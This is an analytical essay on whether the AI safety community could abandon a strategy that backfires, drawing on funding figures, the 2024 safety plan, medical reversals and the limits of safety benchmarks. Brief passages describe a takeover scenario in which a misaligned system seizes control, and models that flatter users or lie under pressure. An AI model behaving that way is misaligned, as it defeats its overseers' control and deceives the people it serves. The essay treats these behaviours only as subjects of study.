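# Whether the AI safety community could abandon a strategy found to backfire

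## What would count as a safety strategy backfiring?

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, organisations, funders and advocates who work to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Its members have put money and careers into a succession of strategies, and critics, many of them members, have argued that some of these made matters worse. Whether the community could give up a strategy after learning that it did harm is an open question. Doctors, police forces and schools have often continued programmes after trials found no benefit or found harm. Judging whether AI safety would do better requires clear definitions of "backfire" and "abandon", because people use "backfire" for several different failures and "abandon" for events in which nobody changed their mind.

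### Who belongs, who pays and who decides

The AI safety community has no test of membership. On the simplest account, research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, though Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that this fits poorly with how many researchers and organisations in the field talk. The community itself is concerned more narrowly with catastrophe. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces it to several older communities that came together around the ideas of AI safety, existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential) and effective altruism (a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time). Members now work in small nonprofits, universities, government testing institutes and frontier AI companies such as OpenAI,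 Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general models.

AI safety experts fear a range of outcomes. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), Euan McLean interviewed 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024. The most common fear was takeover. In this scenario, a company builds a highly capable system whose goals differ from what its operators intended, and the system seizes control because control helps with almost any goal. Seven of the 17 accepted this to some degree and two rejected it. Others worried about extreme inequality, or about a collapse of trust in institutions such as banks and courts. The sample was not representative, and it included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field.

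Philanthropists pay for much of the work outside companies and governments, and Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder. Coefficient Giving, which called itself Open Philanthropy until late 2025, draws mainly on the wealth of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Rough figures for the whole group of funders in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from the grantmaking platform Manifund, add up to about $566 million for 2025. Coefficient Giving supplied about 72 percent of that, on a slightly wider definition of its AI work. The expected total for 2026 is about $1.85 billion, with a little over half coming from Coefficient Giving. These totals count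 some money twice because funders give to one another. The newcomers include the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI. Manifund expects the foundation to give $250 million in 2026, after nothing in 2025.

A funder of that size can end its own support for a strategy, but neither it nor anyone else can end the strategy itself. In *Decision-making and decentralisation in EA* (2023), William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, wrote that the movement, which overlaps with the AI safety community, has no chief executive or leadership team, and that no organisation regards itself as responsible for the whole. Calls for "something" to be done tend to produce no action unless they are addressed to a particular person or project. The AI safety community is, if anything, even more loosely organised, since it includes company employees and civil servants who have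 no obligations to effective altruism.

MacAskill also gives a reason why bad projects survive under such conditions, the "unilateralist's curse". Assessments of any project will vary, and the people who rate it most highly will go ahead, even if it is a bad idea overall. Suppose ten groups could each carry on a harmful strategy, and each independently has a one-in-five chance of misjudging it as good. The chance that all ten stop is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. Real groups read each other's arguments, so their errors are not independent, but having more groups still makes it more likely that at least one will continue.

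The community also has no arbiter whose ruling everyone would accept. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* recounts how researchers worried about existential risk from AI built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities. Two of the people who spoke to McLean complained that much of the research appears only on the community's own web forums, with less peer review than it would get in journals.

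### A strategy by example: the plan of 2024

A strategy here means a course of action that many people follow, or that receives a lot of money, because of a stated explanation of how it reduces risk. A good example is the plan for "victory" as it looked in mid-2024. Lawrence Chan, a researcher who helped write an early proposal for voluntary safety commitments by AI companies, sketched that plan in the first part of *Have we already lost?* (April 2026).

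The strategy had three steps. The first was to gain time, mainly through responsible scaling policies, which are a company's published rules on the safeguards that particular AI capabilities require before it continues development. A less popular way to gain time was for one company to get so far ahead of the others that it could spend some months on safety. The second step was to build AI systems strong enough to help with research, but not too strong, and to find techniques for controlling them. These techniques only had to work on models that could double or triple researchers' productivity. The third step was to use this help to develop technical and policy solutions. Chan thinks the third step got the least effort, and that many people hoped to improvise it.

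People who backed the plan assumed that nobody could halt AI development soon, but that politicians and companies might agree to conditional pauses. They also assumed that humans lacked the time and ability to solve the technical problems alone, that fairly weak AI systems could do much useful work, and that researchers could specify the problems well enough to hand them over. They committed money and careers on this basis. They invested heavily in Anthropic as a place to do research and pioneer commitments, and they trained for work on evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities. They also developed methods that worked on existing models and explored harder approaches, such as reverse-engineering neural networks, that AI labour might later complete.

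One commenter on Chan's post objected that this was "the Constellation Plan", named after a research centre, and not the plan of the whole field; Lightcone, another organisation in the community, had worked to keep other plans alive. The interviews of 2023 and 2024 support the commenter. Three of the people McLean spoke to wanted to slow AI development down, and one wanted to speed up open-source AI to keep power from concentrating. Another, Evan Hubinger, criticised the company Conjecture for opposing responsible scaling policies because they did not go far enough, so the plan's first step had opponents inside the community from the start. Chan claims that the community put great effort into every one of the approaches, which can be true even if the plan was not the whole field's. Any verdict on the 2024 plan would still apply to only one cluster of people, however large.

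Different parts of the plan call for different verdicts. By 2026 Chan doubted that companies' unilateral commitments would hold. Chan also thought that the more ambitious research had largely not succeeded, but that the improvised methods had kept working at higher levels of capability than some had expected. None of these judgments is a claim that the plan did harm.

### Four verdicts

A strategy backfires if it makes catastrophe more likely than it would have been without the strategy. Once people follow a strategy, no one can observe what would have happened otherwise. So a rise in risk over the years does not show that the strategy backfired, because the risk might have risen faster without it. A strategy can also backfire while risk falls, if the risk would have fallen further without it.

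Whether a strategy has backfired also depends on what it is compared with. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, told McLean that most of what people in the field do seems to be a mistake, in that it is perhaps three times worse than what they would do if they understood the situation better. A strategy can be that much worse than the best alternative and still lower the risk. Adam Gleave, who heads the research nonprofit FAR AI, made a more serious charge, saying of the community's track record that "it quite possibly has been harmful for the world."

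Safety work could raise the risk from AI by advancing capabilities, which is the route that community members discuss most. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including in situations that nobody tested. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, whatever its effect on their safety. If alignment research also makes models more useful, it may lead to dangerous systems sooner and leave less time to prepare for them.

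Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example of work that serves both safety and commercial goals. People compare a language model's answers and mark the better ones. Engineers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the first model until its answers score well with the second. The resulting model follows instructions better, which makes it easier to steer and to sell.

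When McLean asked whether a favoured line of research might speed up capabilities, the respondents commonly rejected the framing, because nearly all useful safety research does so to some extent. Ajeya Cotra thought work was bad if it added raw power without adding to understanding or control, but worth doing if it added greatly to understanding, even if it sped up capabilities. On that view, showing that a strategy sped up capabilities would not be enough to show that it backfired, because its benefits could outweigh that harm.

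People have accused very different strategies of backfiring. Concern for safety helped bring about OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and five respondents thought the existence of these companies was probably bad. Three thought campaigning for a pause was probably bad. One of the three, Nora Belrose, had argued that a pause would force researchers to test their ideas on weak models and push capabilities research to places with looser rules.

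These disputes go better if the parties say which of four verdicts they have in mind, because each calls for a different response.

An ineffective strategy barely changes the risk. It wastes money and years of people's careers, and the sensible response is to wind it down in an orderly way, with people finishing work that is nearly done and writing up what they learned.

People should stop a harmful strategy even if they have no better one to replace it. Delay does further harm as well as wasting money, which is a reason to act on weaker evidence than they would require before ending a strategy that is merely useless. They may also have a duty to warn others or repair the damage, because stopping may not end the harm. A published training method can't be withdrawn, and a company keeps operating after its early supporters lose faith in it.

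Some strategies are harmful only in some futures. Ben Cottier, who favoured research on governing AI, conceded to McLean that regulation might slow careful countries and let reckless ones reach powerful AI first. Suppose a law lowers the risk by four percentage points if rival countries adopt similar rules and raises it by six if they do not. The law then lowers the expected risk only if the chance that rivals follow exceeds 60 percent. Two people who agree on these effects could still disagree about whether to support the law, because one expects rivals to follow and the other does not. Instead of abandoning such a law outright, it makes more sense to attach conditions to it, try to persuade rivals to adopt similar rules, and watch for signs of whether they will.

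The last verdict is that a strategy was good when people began it and became harmful later. Hubinger's defence of MIRI's highly theoretical research makes a similar but weaker claim, that theory was the best work available when no highly capable general-purpose models existed to experiment on, but no longer was a few years later. A strategy that could become harmful is publishing striking demonstrations of what AI can do, which may mostly alert officials while few people are paying attention, but mostly attract investment once everybody is. The response to this verdict is to stop without condemning the people who started. It may be the easiest verdict for a strategy's defenders to accept, since they don't have to admit to an error. But if the damage has already been done and can't be reversed, the strategy may still be worth continuing.

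### Who abandons, and how it would show

Abandoning a strategy means withdrawing money, staff and endorsement from it because of evidence against it. The reason for the withdrawal is harder to observe than the withdrawal itself, and the signs an outsider should look for depend on who is abandoning the strategy.

A person abandons a strategy by moving to other work and saying publicly what evidence changed their mind. A new job alone proves little, since people change jobs for many reasons. An organisation abandons a strategy when it closes the programme, reassigns the staff, stops hiring for the work, drops it from its plans and explains why. A funder does so by declining to renew grants across a whole line of work, even to teams it otherwise admires. Grant records can help show this, but they are incomplete, so a gap in them is weak evidence that a funder has abandoned the work. Manifund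 notes that Coefficient Giving's public database omits the largest AI safety grant Coefficient Giving had ever made, $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

The field as a whole abandons a strategy only when many such decisions add up, and nobody announces it. The evidence would be a fall in the strategy's share of grants, vacancies and training places across independent organisations. Until then, an exit can easily be undone when an employer replaces the researcher who left or a second funder supports the grantee whom the first one dropped.

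Many events can be mistaken for the abandonment of a strategy. In August 2026 EA Funds, a grantmaking project within effective altruism, closed its Long-Term Future Fund, which had supported early-stage AI safety work since 2017. According to Manifund, the fund's recorded giving had already dropped from $5–6 million a year to $1.2 million in 2025. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) attributes the closure to other funders entering the area, the managers preferring other work, and unusual grants causing legal trouble for the parent organisation, not to donors turning against small early-stage grants. The strategy of making such grants continued. EA Funds opened a Transformative AI Fund with much the same scope and about $0.9 million from the old fund, and some of the managers went on making grants elsewhere. The new fund is not just the old one renamed, and Giving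 What We Can declined in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* to carry over its assessment of the old fund because the team and the scope had changed.

Manifund's bulletin lists several more such cases. Coefficient Giving closed its funding for career changes in September 2026, after handing the programme to the training organisation BlueDot Impact with a grant to support it. Schmidt Sciences, a science foundation, now runs its AI safety work under the name "Science of Trustworthy AI", and the old programme's web page no longer works. The Future of Life Institute has paused its PhD fellowship while it reassesses the programme, which may or may not be the first step of a real abandonment. The Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the money seems never to have appeared, and the plan is no longer on the fund's website.

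That last kind of drift is the hardest to classify, because the funder withdraws its money and endorsement without giving a reason. Anything it learned stays private, so another funder can adopt the same strategy a few years later without knowing that an earlier one dropped it.

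## What happens in other fields when a programme proves harmful?

Medicine and crime prevention offer clearer cases than AI safety, because researchers there have measured harm in randomised trials, in which chance decides who receives the treatment, and other records show what practitioners did next. Of four programmes that did harm in such trials, doctors cut back two sharply within about a year, while the other two continued. The D.A.R.E. drug-education programme is often mentioned alongside these four, but it was mostly ineffective rather than harmful.

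### Two treatments that doctors dropped quickly

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors could prescribe drugs that suppress the extra beats, but nobody knew whether this prevented deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. Its investigators tried three such drugs on 2,309 patients with few or no symptoms. They kept the 1,727 whose extra beats the drugs suppressed, and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. So the treatment had seemed to work for everyone in the comparison.

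The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives results after an average of ten months. Of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide, 56 (7.7 percent) had died, compared with 22 (3.0 percent) of the 725 on placebo. The final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), reports 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, but does not explain the mechanism.

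An independent safety board reviewed the figures and recommended removing both drugs from the trial. According to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Heart Drugs Are Withdrawn After Death Rate Rises*, federal officials announced this the following week and advised doctors to reserve the drugs for patients with life-threatening arrhythmias. About 200,000 people were taking them, and officials believed most had milder conditions. The chairman of the trial's steering committee said he was "truly stunned and shocked".

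Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997) report in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide* that sales of this type of drug fell by 75 percent. Sales of the broader class fell by only 12 percent in the year after the trial. The two drugs had never held more than a fifth of that market, and doctors went on prescribing older drugs in the class that CAST had not tested. *Doctors are prescribing fewer and safer antiarrhythmic drugs than in the 1980s*, a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, puts prescriptions for the class at 5.5 million in 1995 and 2.4 million in 2000, and calls the change slow. Much of this prescribing was for other rhythm disorders, so it did not necessarily go against the trial's findings.

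Encainide (Enkaid) stayed on sale until December 1991. *Bristol-Myers Squibb Phasing Out Enkaid*, in the trade newsletter Pink Sheet, reported that no regulator had ordered the withdrawal. The manufacturer cited continuing uncertainty about CAST and the growing number of alternatives. It was also close to launching its own new heart-rhythm drug, which was a major factor in the newsletter's view.

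Anderson and colleagues were responding to Thomas Moore's book *Deadly Medicine*, which alleged that the new drugs had killed people on the scale of a war. They found that the US death rate from coronary disease fell steadily, from 126 per 100,000 people in 1985 to 103 in 1990, with no rise while the drugs were popular. They concluded that the figures ruled out 6,000 to 25,000 extra deaths a year. The harm in everyday practice may well have been smaller than Moore thought, but anyone watching only the national death rate would have missed the danger that the trial revealed.

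US pharmacies filled 58 million prescriptions for hormone therapy after menopause in 1995 and 90 million in 1999, according to *National use of postmenopausal hormone therapy* (2004), which attributes the growth to a widespread belief in the treatment's health benefits. The evidence for those benefits came largely from observational studies, which compare women who happened to take hormones with women who did not.

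The Women's Health Initiative, a federally funded study, tested the belief by assigning 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to a combined oestrogen and progestin pill or a placebo. The trial was due to run for 8.5 years, but its monitoring board recommended stopping after an average of 5.2, when breast cancers crossed a boundary for harm. *Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (2002) reports that for every 10,000 women taking the pill for a year, there were 7 more coronary events, 8 more strokes, 8 more blood clots in the lungs and 8 more invasive breast cancers. There were also 6 fewer colorectal cancers and 5 fewer hip fractures. The pill had no measurable effect on deaths overall.

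These risks were far smaller than those in CAST, yet use fell almost as sharply. In the first half of 2003, prescriptions for Prempro, the leading combined pill, were 66 percent lower than a year earlier. Prescriptions for Premarin, which contains only oestrogen and was not the treatment in this trial, fell by 33 percent. An earlier hormone trial, HERS, had much less influence. *Recent trends in hormone therapy utilization and breast cancer incidence rates* reports that in Marin County, California, use of combined hormones fell by 14 percent in the three years after HERS appeared in 1998 and by 57 percent in the years after the 2002 trial.

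The retreat probably went too far. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy Use Among Postmenopausal Women* (Yang and Toriola, 2024) estimates that the share of postmenopausal American women on hormones fell from 26.9 percent in 1999 to 4.7 percent by early 2020, with the largest falls among women aged 52 to 64. But the trial had provided evidence only against taking the combined pill to prevent chronic disease, and had not tested whether a younger woman with severe hot flushes should take hormones for a few years.

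In February 2026 the US drug regulator, the FDA, removed statements about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from the most prominent warning on six hormone products (FDA, 2026). It cited trials in which women who started hormone therapy within ten years of menopause had lower mortality. Shaw Local's *FDA removes menopause hormone therapy warning after 20 years* (2026) notes that the risks of heart disease and breast cancer remain in a less prominent part of the label. Prescribing had begun to recover before the regulator acted. *Dana Sarnak, PhD, and Wen Shen, MD, on trends in menopause hormone therapy* (Sarnak, 2026) discusses an analysis of 103,488 patients that found 61 prescriptions per 1,000 patients in early 2026, up from between 18 and 28 in the years to 2024.

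*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* makes a similar complaint about the response to CAST. It accepts the trial's warning for the patients studied but argues that doctors extended it to other heart conditions without direct evidence. A field that abandons a practice quickly can also abandon uses of it that the evidence didn't cover.

### Two programmes that carried on

In 2001 a trial in Leuven, Belgium, found that fewer intensive care patients died when staff used insulin to keep their blood sugar between 80 and 110 milligrams per decilitre. This practice, known as tight glucose control, then spread to other hospitals. According to a blog post from the Society of Hospital Medicine, quality campaigns, including the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, added it to their "bundles", sets of measures that hospitals carry out together. Most later studies found no benefit, and researchers stopped two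 of them early because too many patients' blood sugar fell dangerously low.

A much larger trial, NICE-SUGAR, settled the matter for most specialists in 2009. Its investigators assigned 6,104 patients either to a tight target of 81 to 108 or to a looser one of 180 or less, according to Wiki Journal Club's *NICE-SUGAR*. The trial's own report put deaths within 90 days at 27.5 percent under the tight target and 24.9 percent under the looser one.

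Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control*, studied whether American hospitals stopped controlling glucose tightly after the NICE-SUGAR trial. They used the records of 353,464 patients in 113 intensive care units between 2001 and 2012, and judged how tightly staff were controlling glucose by each patient's most extreme reading on the first day. Before the Leuven trial, 17.2 percent of patients had readings in the tight range. After it, that share grew by a relative 1.7 percent each quarter. After NICE-SUGAR, the share did not change. Withdrawing a practice after evidence turns against it is called de-adoption, and its failure here is striking because the same units had responded to the favourable trial.

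The measure is indirect because a glucose reading does not show how much insulin a patient received, as 2 Minute Medicine's *Tight glycemic control common in ICUs despite evidence based literature* notes. Niven and colleagues also found that the share of patients with dangerously low blood sugar immediately fell by 22.4 percent. Staff may have become more careful to avoid these lows without giving up the target.

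*Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand before and after the NICE-SUGAR trial* covers 49 units, nine of which took part in the trial. It reports that none of the 49 used intensive insulin treatment in routine practice before or after the trial, so they had no such practice to abandon.

The other survivor, Scared Straight, began in the 1970s, when prisoners serving life sentences in New Jersey tried to frighten visiting teenagers out of crime with aggressive accounts of prison life. A 1979 television documentary claimed that 16 of 17 participants had stayed out of trouble for three months. It had no comparison group, but more than 30 jurisdictions soon copied the programme. Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues (2013), in *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency*, find its popularity unsurprising because it suited people who wanted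 to get tough on crime, gave prisoners a way to contribute, and in one Maryland version cost less than a dollar per participant.

A trial of the New Jersey programme, published in 1982, found that 41 percent of participants committed new offences within six months, compared with 11 percent of those who did not attend. Three of the eleven agencies that referred the teenagers had not followed the random assignment, so that result is weak evidence on its own. Petrosino and colleagues found nine trials of such visits, with 946 young people, and could combine reoffending figures from seven. Only two of the seven showed statistically significant harm on their own. In the combined results, a visit multiplied the odds of offending by 1.68, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.20 to 2.36. Cochrane's *'Scared straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency*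 reports the same figures. If half of a group would have offended without a visit, that increase means about 63 percent would offend after one. The harm remained when the reviewers left out the two weakest trials.

The first version of this review appeared in 2002. The next year, the governor of Illinois signed a law requiring Chicago's public schools to set up prison tours for pupils at risk of committing crimes. The producer of the 1979 documentary later made a series, *Beyond Scared Straight*, which became the most popular programme in its channel's history.

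That producer, Arnold Shapiro, replied to critics that none of the trials was more recent than 1992 and that the visits had changed since then. Petrosino and colleagues answer that the results show no improvement over time. But the results they can compare run only from 1967 to 1983, which is too early to show how a programme from 2011 performs. Shapiro's point is a reason to run a new trial, but the reviewers found none when they searched again in December 2011.

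### A programme that mostly did not work

Drug Abuse Resistance Education (D.A.R.E.) has brought police officers into American classrooms since 1983 to teach children to stay off drugs. Pan and Bai (2009), in *A Multivariate Approach to a Meta-Analytic Review*, combined 20 studies and found an effect on drug use below the usual threshold for "small". *The Role of Law Enforcement Officers/Police in Drug Prevention within Educational Settings*, a research review, lists that analysis among the null results, separately from studies that found harm.

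*D.A.R.E./keepin' it REAL elementary curriculum* reports that more than 6,000 police agencies still teach D.A.R.E. to over 1.2 million American pupils, but the curriculum has changed. In 2012 D.A.R.E.'s scientific advisory board recommended replacing the one that had done so poorly with a different one, keepin' it REAL.

A defender can say that D.A.R.E. responded correctly to a null result by replacing its lessons, which did not work, and keeping its network of schools and trained officers, which did. A critic can answer that evaluations began in the 1980s and that an organisation without results kept its name, staff and audience for more than two decades. Both descriptions are accurate.

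### How often trials overturn accepted practice

Famous cases cannot show how common such failures are. In *A decade of reversal* (2013), Vinay Prasad and colleagues tried to count them by reading every original article that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. They found 146 reversals, which they defined as cases where a trial found an existing practice no better than a lesser or earlier one. Of the 363 articles that tested standard care, 40.2 percent reversed it and 38 percent reaffirmed it, according to HospiMedica's *Reversal of established medical practice common*.

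This count does not support the conclusion in Advisory Board's *Mayo Clinic 146 common practices we should reconsider* (2013) that about 40 percent of current medical practices may be ineffective. Only 27 percent of the 1,344 articles on medical practices tested an existing one, and those practices were not a random sample. There is more reason for researchers to run an expensive trial when they already doubt a treatment, and for a leading journal to publish the result when it is surprising.

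The share also changes with the sample. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found 396 reversals among 3,017 trials. About 1,640 of those trials tested established practices, which gives a reversal rate of 24 percent. The same calculation gives 13 percent (64 out of 495) for *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, which covers leading cancer journals from 2009 to 2018.

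All three counts mix useless practices with harmful ones, so none of them measures how often medicine backfires. They also do not cover what doctors did afterwards. But they show that well-trained people who see patients every day can believe for years in treatments that do not help.

### What separates fast exits from slow ones

The size of the harm does not explain who abandoned a harmful practice. Tight glucose control led to about 260 extra deaths per 10,000 patients in NICE-SUGAR, yet American hospitals hardly changed their practice. Use of the combined hormone pill fell sharply even though it caused no measurable increase in deaths.

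Four other conditions seem to matter: a decisive trial, somebody who can cut off the money or the supply, a ready substitute, and a decision-maker who did not launch the programme. This list is inferred from a few well-known cases whose outcomes were known beforehand, and there are too few cases to separate the effects of the four conditions.

| Programme | Decisive trial of harm | Someone able to cut it off | Ready substitute | Decision-makers without a stake | Use afterwards |
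|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide and flecainide | Yes | Regulator and makers | Other drugs, or none | Safety board and regulator | Fell fast |
| Combined hormone pill | Yes | Each patient, for herself | Partial, for symptoms | Safety board and patients | Fell fast, probably too far |
| Tight glucose control | Yes | Nobody outside the hospitals | A looser target | Few | Hardly changed in the US |
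| Scared Straight | Only after pooling small trials | No single body | Doing nothing | Some | Continued |
| D.A.R.E. | No, mostly null results | No single body | A new curriculum | Few | New content, same organisation |

A decisive trial helps, as the contrast between HERS and the Women's Health Initiative suggests, but it isn't enough. American intensive care units didn't change course after one in 2009. Scared Straight had no decisive trial. The evidence against it came in small pieces over 25 years, so a supporter could dismiss each piece on its own while citing a success rate from television.

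The best comparison for the second condition comes from one London hospital, because the staff and the kind of patient stayed the same. *Impact of Trials on Clinical Practice* followed 1,150 admissions for septic shock between 2005 and 2013. Doctors used steroids less after an unfavourable trial. They stopped using another drug, activated protein C, after it too had an unfavourable trial and its manufacturer took it off the market. A manufacturer could not end tight glucose control this way, because hospitals need insulin anyway.

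None of these cases shows an insurer or a government ending a harmful programme by refusing to pay. They support that part of the condition only indirectly. Scared Straight cost so little that there was hardly a budget to cut, and thousands of separate police agencies deliver D.A.R.E. In AI safety, Coefficient Giving could withdraw money from harmful work it funds, but not from work that companies pay for themselves.

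Having a substitute seems to help those with the most to lose give up a harmful programme. Bristol-Myers Squibb stopped selling encainide when it had another drug on the way, and D.A.R.E. changed its lessons when it could keep its officers. But many intensive care units kept the tight glucose target even though the looser one was an easy substitute and saved work. One hospital estimated that each glucose measurement took a nurse about seven minutes. And many women gave up hormones without an equally good treatment for their symptoms.

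Those women also illustrate the last condition. They had not designed the treatment or built a career on it, they learned of the risk from the news as well as from their doctors, and they could stop on their own, whereas a patient on a ventilator can't choose a glucose target. Experiments on escalation of commitment, people's tendency to put more into a failing course they are responsible for, also suggest that newcomers find it easier to stop. But newcomers can still miss or ignore the evidence. The governor who signed the Illinois law had not invented prison visits, but signed it a year after the review that found them harmful.

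## Could anyone show that a safety strategy had backfired?

Doctors compared patients who took two heart drugs with similar patients who did not, and learned that the drugs were killing people. Nobody can make that comparison for a strategy meant to protect the whole world. People who suspect that a safety strategy has backfired have to argue from weaker evidence, and the strategy's supporters can usually explain that evidence another way.

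### One history and no control group

The investigators in the heart drug trial CAST could see the harm only because they had 1,455 patients. If they had enrolled just one, a death on a drug would have been weak evidence against it, because some patients died without it, and survival would have been weak evidence in its favour, because more than 90 percent survived either way. AI has only one history, in which people either followed a strategy or didn't, so its outcome would be similarly weak evidence about that strategy.

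The outcome that matters also hasn't happened yet. If a strategy raised the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 15 percent, the most likely result would still be no catastrophe, and supporters would probably conclude that they had been right. For now, everyone has to judge strategies by intermediate signs such as laws, budgets, release dates and test scores.

Drug trials also rely on one patient's treatment not affecting the next patient, but AI companies watch each other. In October 2022 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, emailed the board about releasing a small language model that people could run at home. He wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to get funding (court records quoted in Willison, 2026). Such a release might slow rivals down, or it might show them what was possible. All of them could see it, so there would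 be no unaffected group of rivals for comparison.

Governments react to each other too. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in September 2026, while AI companies were asking for help in slowing down, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America could not pause because China would not. The effect of an American campaign for a pause therefore depends partly on what American officials believe about China, and a study of American companies alone would not capture this dependence.

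### Safety scores that rise with capability

Without outcomes to count, researchers rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers present many benchmarks as measures of safety, and a strategy's supporters could cite rising scores as a sign that it works. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether such scores rise simply because models become more capable.

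The researchers took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning and put them on a common scale. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the twelve scores that varied most across the models. This sum, which captured about 71 percent of the variation, became each model's capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark and measured how well the rankings matched. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other, so a safety benchmark that correlates that strongly with the capability score adds little information beyond what a capability test provides.

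| Benchmark (higher scores mean safer) | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral norms (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 0.33 |
| Resisting automated attacks on safeguards (GCG) | −0.28 |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion (Sycophancy) | −0.67 |
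| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. A strategy that only brought more capable models sooner would raise many of these scores, and its supporters could report progress in ethics and truthfulness while the time left to prepare shrank. The benchmarks at the bottom of the table could lead to the opposite error. More capable models flatter users more and know more about weapons, so a useful strategy could look harmful if those scores kept falling for unrelated reasons. The dispute over RLHF is partly about this problem, since people tend to prefer the answers of more capable models.

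Ren and colleagues also call alignment theory, which derives present research problems from imagined future dangers, a counterproductive guide for research. Their correlations show only that particular tests do not distinguish safety from capability. The research behind those tests could still be useful, useless or harmful. A property that improves with capability may also be real and important, in which case Ren and colleagues advise researchers to let it improve and work on problems that will persist.

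Later work has produced better tests but no agreed measure of safety. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separated honesty from accuracy by testing whether models lie under pressure. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, so capability alone does not raise this score. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that helped to produce both benchmark studies, now publishes a Risk Index that averages six tests of hazardous behaviour, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. An average like this can hide differences in how a model performs across tests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that a single underlying ability explained only 47 percent of the variation. The best description needed three abilities.

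In the broadest follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests with the same safety label often ranked the models in quite different orders. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to each other, sometimes because more capable models did worse. Desai and colleagues caution that the tests may agree weakly because these concepts have many sides, not because the tests are badly designed.

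One of their examples is BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. In 2024 Ren and colleagues complained that Google DeepMind had cited part of BBQ as evidence of safety when that part mostly tracked capability. Two years later Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ is more closely related to reasoning than to other measures of bias. They also found that it is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model, so the published evidence against it had not ended its use.

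Small samples also make it harder to show that a strategy has backfired. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared models' ability to recognise harmless behaviour with their tendency not to carry out harmful tasks. The correlation was −0.64 among seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but +0.02 among 18. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Someone who compared seven AI companies or seven countries could just as easily find a pattern by chance.

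Most benchmarks also leave out the failures that worry the AI safety community most. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81 percent test only risks that researchers already understand and that just 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the science of evaluating frontier AI as "not fully mature".

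### How far weak signs can move two people

Weak evidence can still add up. Suppose Ana thinks a strategy has a 20 percent chance of being harmful and Ben thinks the chance is 5 percent. Four signs of harm then appear, each twice as likely if the strategy is harmful as if it is not.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, is simplest to apply using odds. Ana's odds of harm start at 1 to 4 and Ben's at 1 to 19. Each sign doubles the odds, so the four together multiply them by 16 if they are independent. Ana's odds become 4 to 1, which is 80 percent, and Ben's become 16 to 19, which is about 46 percent. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence. If each would drop a strategy once it was more likely harmful than not, Ana would stop and Ben would carry on.

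In practice, the signs are rarely independent. Four critical essays may all rely on one forum post, and four companies may all speed up because chips became cheaper. The table shows what happens when the four signs provide less evidence than they seem to.

| What the four signs amount to | Odds multiply by | Ana, who began at 20% | Ben, who began at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent pieces of evidence | 16 | 80% | 46% |
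| Two independent pieces, each seen twice | 4 | 50% | 17% |
| One piece, seen four times | 2 | 33% | 10% |

A critic who counts copies of the same evidence as new evidence will become far too sure that a strategy caused harm. A supporter can make the opposite mistake by dismissing each sign of harm as too weak on its own. Someone could dismiss the small trials of Scared Straight in the same way.

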